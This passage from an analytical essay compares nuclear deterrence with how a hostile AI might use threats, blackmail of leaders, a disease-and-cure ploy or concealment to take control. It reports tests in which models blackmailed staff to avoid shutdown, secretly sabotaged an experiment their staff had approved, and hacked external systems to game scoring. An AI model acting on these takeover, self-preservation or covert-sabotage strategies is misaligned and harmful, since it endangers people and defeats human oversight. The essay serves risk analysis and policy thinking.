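Governments would probably disagree about how threatening the AI's actions were. One that profited from trading with the AI might see a step as harmless expansion, while another saw it as the start of a takeover. Pakistan had one main opponent in Kashmir, whereas an AI that faced many governments could hope that they would argue until it was too late to act.

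Fighting is also more likely to stay small when both sides recognise the same limits. Goldstein uses Schelling's examples, such as rivers, borders and the distinction between soldiers and civilians. These limits tend to hold because each side can answer a violation in kind. An AI might have no civilians or cities that humans could spare in return for it sparing theirs, and its computers might be in the middle of human cities.

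In Goldstein's illustration, each side gets 0.4 if both keep a war limited and 0.1 if neither does. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each side therefore does best by doing what the other does. On these figures, holding back is the better choice only if the other side is more than 50% likely to hold back too.

Goldstein suggests creating the missing limits deliberately. People could give AI systems a territory of their own, such as Antarctica, or publish a list matching each human city with a cluster of computers. An agreed cap on an AI's computing power might also give outsiders a clear standard for judging who had broken the rules, as the Line of Control did at Kargil. But people would have to be able to detect when the AI exceeded the cap. Software is easier to hide than soldiers, and India failed to notice for months that soldiers were moving onto its own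 mountains.

### When demands would make more sense

An AI would have more reason to make demands if it needed something only people could provide, such as chips or access to a laboratory. It might also want people to release locked-away copies of itself. These are specific requests that a government could grant and the AI could check, unlike a general demand for submission.

Demands would also be easier to believe if the AI had already begun to do harm that only it could stop. Shulman describes an AI that releases a slow disease and offers the cure to those who surrender, which is close to what U3 does. This AI has already carried out its threat, unlike Schelling's man with a bomb, and people can save themselves only by accepting its terms. But because the harm has already begun, they also have much less to lose by fighting.

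Private threats against individuals might work better than threats against countries. Shulman suggests that an AI that had broken into enough computers could learn leaders' secrets and movements, and threaten their lives. The AI would lose little by carrying out such a threat. It could demand a single act, such as signing an order or ignoring a warning, and the victim could give in without the public humiliation a government faces. Sechser and Fuhrmann studied threats between states, so the poor record of nuclear demands is weak evidence about this kind of blackmail.

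The main danger for the AI would be exposure, since everyone it threatened would learn that it was hostile. If each target had a 10% chance of reporting the threat, the chance that at least one of ten would do so would be about 65%. An AI might therefore blackmail a few people in important positions, but trying to control a government this way would be a large risk.

### When an AI would need neither

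Anyone who is threatened learns that they have an enemy, so an AI that can stay hidden until it no longer needs people has little reason to make threats. An AI that can win at once also has little reason to make them. Goldstein leaves much weaker and much stronger AIs out of his analysis because he thinks the weaker ones would pose little danger and the stronger ones would have no need to bargain.

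A shield would be most useful to an AI between those extremes, one that people have discovered and cannot safely destroy, but that still needs people. India and Pakistan have relied on nuclear deterrence for decades, but an AI that improved quickly might need a shield for only a few months. If it improved slowly, or had trouble building its own chip factories, the dangerous period could last for years.

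A hostile AI might find it harder to stay hidden than Clymer's story suggests. Shulman points out that an AI in training has to do well whenever people evaluate its work, and that developers can set traps to see whether it will misbehave. He thinks no human conspiracy has ever faced such constant inspection. This is one reason he put the chance of a forcible AI takeover, by any route, at only one in four or one in five.

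### What existing systems have done

In 2025 Anthropic tested models from several companies in fictional workplaces, and some of them blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*. In its original post, reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Anthropic wrote that models from every major developer it tested were willing to do some kind of serious harm. It knew of no real cases at the time.

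In the best-known experiments on AI blackmail, the models mostly used threats to stop people from shutting them down. This is closer to deterrence than to compellence, even though blackmail sounds like compellence.

Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the blackmail test. According to a passage from Anthropic's technical report, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Haiku 4.5 often recognised the scenarios as tests, so Anthropic did not trust its behaviour as a guide to real situations. Anthropic also found that training a model on scenarios very like the test could reduce blackmail without improving its behaviour elsewhere.

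The failures researchers found in 2026 involved more secrecy and fewer threats. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, put each of twelve models in a simulated AI company whose staff had overruled the model's objections to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid this from the staff in 11 of them. In one run, it reasoned that people would notice if it cancelled the job and would probably restart it. It wrote, "The key, then, is to intervene subtly," and chose a fait accompli that nobody was supposed to notice.

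Ten of the other eleven models never interfered secretly, although most of them sometimes blocked or changed the experiment openly. These figures don't show how often this would happen in ordinary use, because Lynch and colleagues had searched for scenarios that would produce bad behaviour, and Gemini mentioned in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. The researchers also mention a real case of compellence on a very small scale, in which an AI agent published a personal attack on a man who had rejected its contribution to a software project, to make him change his mind.

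The most serious incidents disclosed in 2026 were break-ins. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the agents had coordinated the attack over several days on a message board they had no permission to use. According to Greenblatt's summary (2026), about 1,200 agents used the board, and they were trying to get a test's scoring system to accept cheating. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, published by Planned Obsolescence, Cotra called the attack a major warning shot.

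Anthropic disclosed later that month that its models had also gained access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic said the earliest cases dated from April. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reported that Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, and that they appear to have believed it.

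In both sets of incidents, the agents acted without asking, which looks more like a fait accompli than a demand. But OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test, and Anthropic's mistook their targets for practice ones. The public accounts do not describe agents using threats to keep what they had gained. The contrast with 2025 may also come mostly from the settings, since the fictional office included someone the model could blackmail, while the hacking tests gave it systems to attack.

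Neither the blackmail experiments nor the break-ins involved the power to threaten a catastrophe. Payne's simulated crises did, but his scoring penalised a side that stopped to hold its gains. Anthropic says a tendency to blackmail does not pose a catastrophic risk at current levels of ability, but that its checks cannot yet rule out Claude choosing to take catastrophic action on its own.

### How far the failure of nuclear demands should reassure anyone

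Nuclear states have rarely got what they wanted by threatening to use their weapons, which gives some reason to doubt that an AI could win control of a country with an ultimatum. While the AI still depended on people, it would be threatening to destroy its own supplies. Governments would also have no assurance that the AI would stop after its first demand.

This is limited comfort, because carrying out most of the threats in the historical record would have been ruinous for the states that made them. An AI with its own power stations and factories might lose much less than a government by starting a catastrophe. If Shulman is right that it would also care little about losing individual copies of itself, its threats could be more believable than those of any nuclear state.

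Nuclear weapons have a better record of deterring attacks than of winning concessions. Pakistan's arsenal has helped to prevent an Indian invasion, but the Line of Control has not moved. An AI might also have little need for concessions, because a few years without interference would let it grow stronger, and that might be worth more to it than anything governments would agree to hand over. By analogy, if a hostile AI had to act openly before it could survive without people, it would more plausibly use catastrophic leverage to keep them from interfering than to make demands. Hiding would probably suit it better than either.

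The limits of nuclear shields give more reason for hope against a hostile AI than the failure of nuclear demands does. At Kargil and in Kherson, nuclear weapons discouraged the largest responses but did not stop the defender from recovering lost ground. People might similarly be able to restrict such an AI's electricity, chips and network connections without trying to destroy it all at once. They would have to start while it still depended on people for these.
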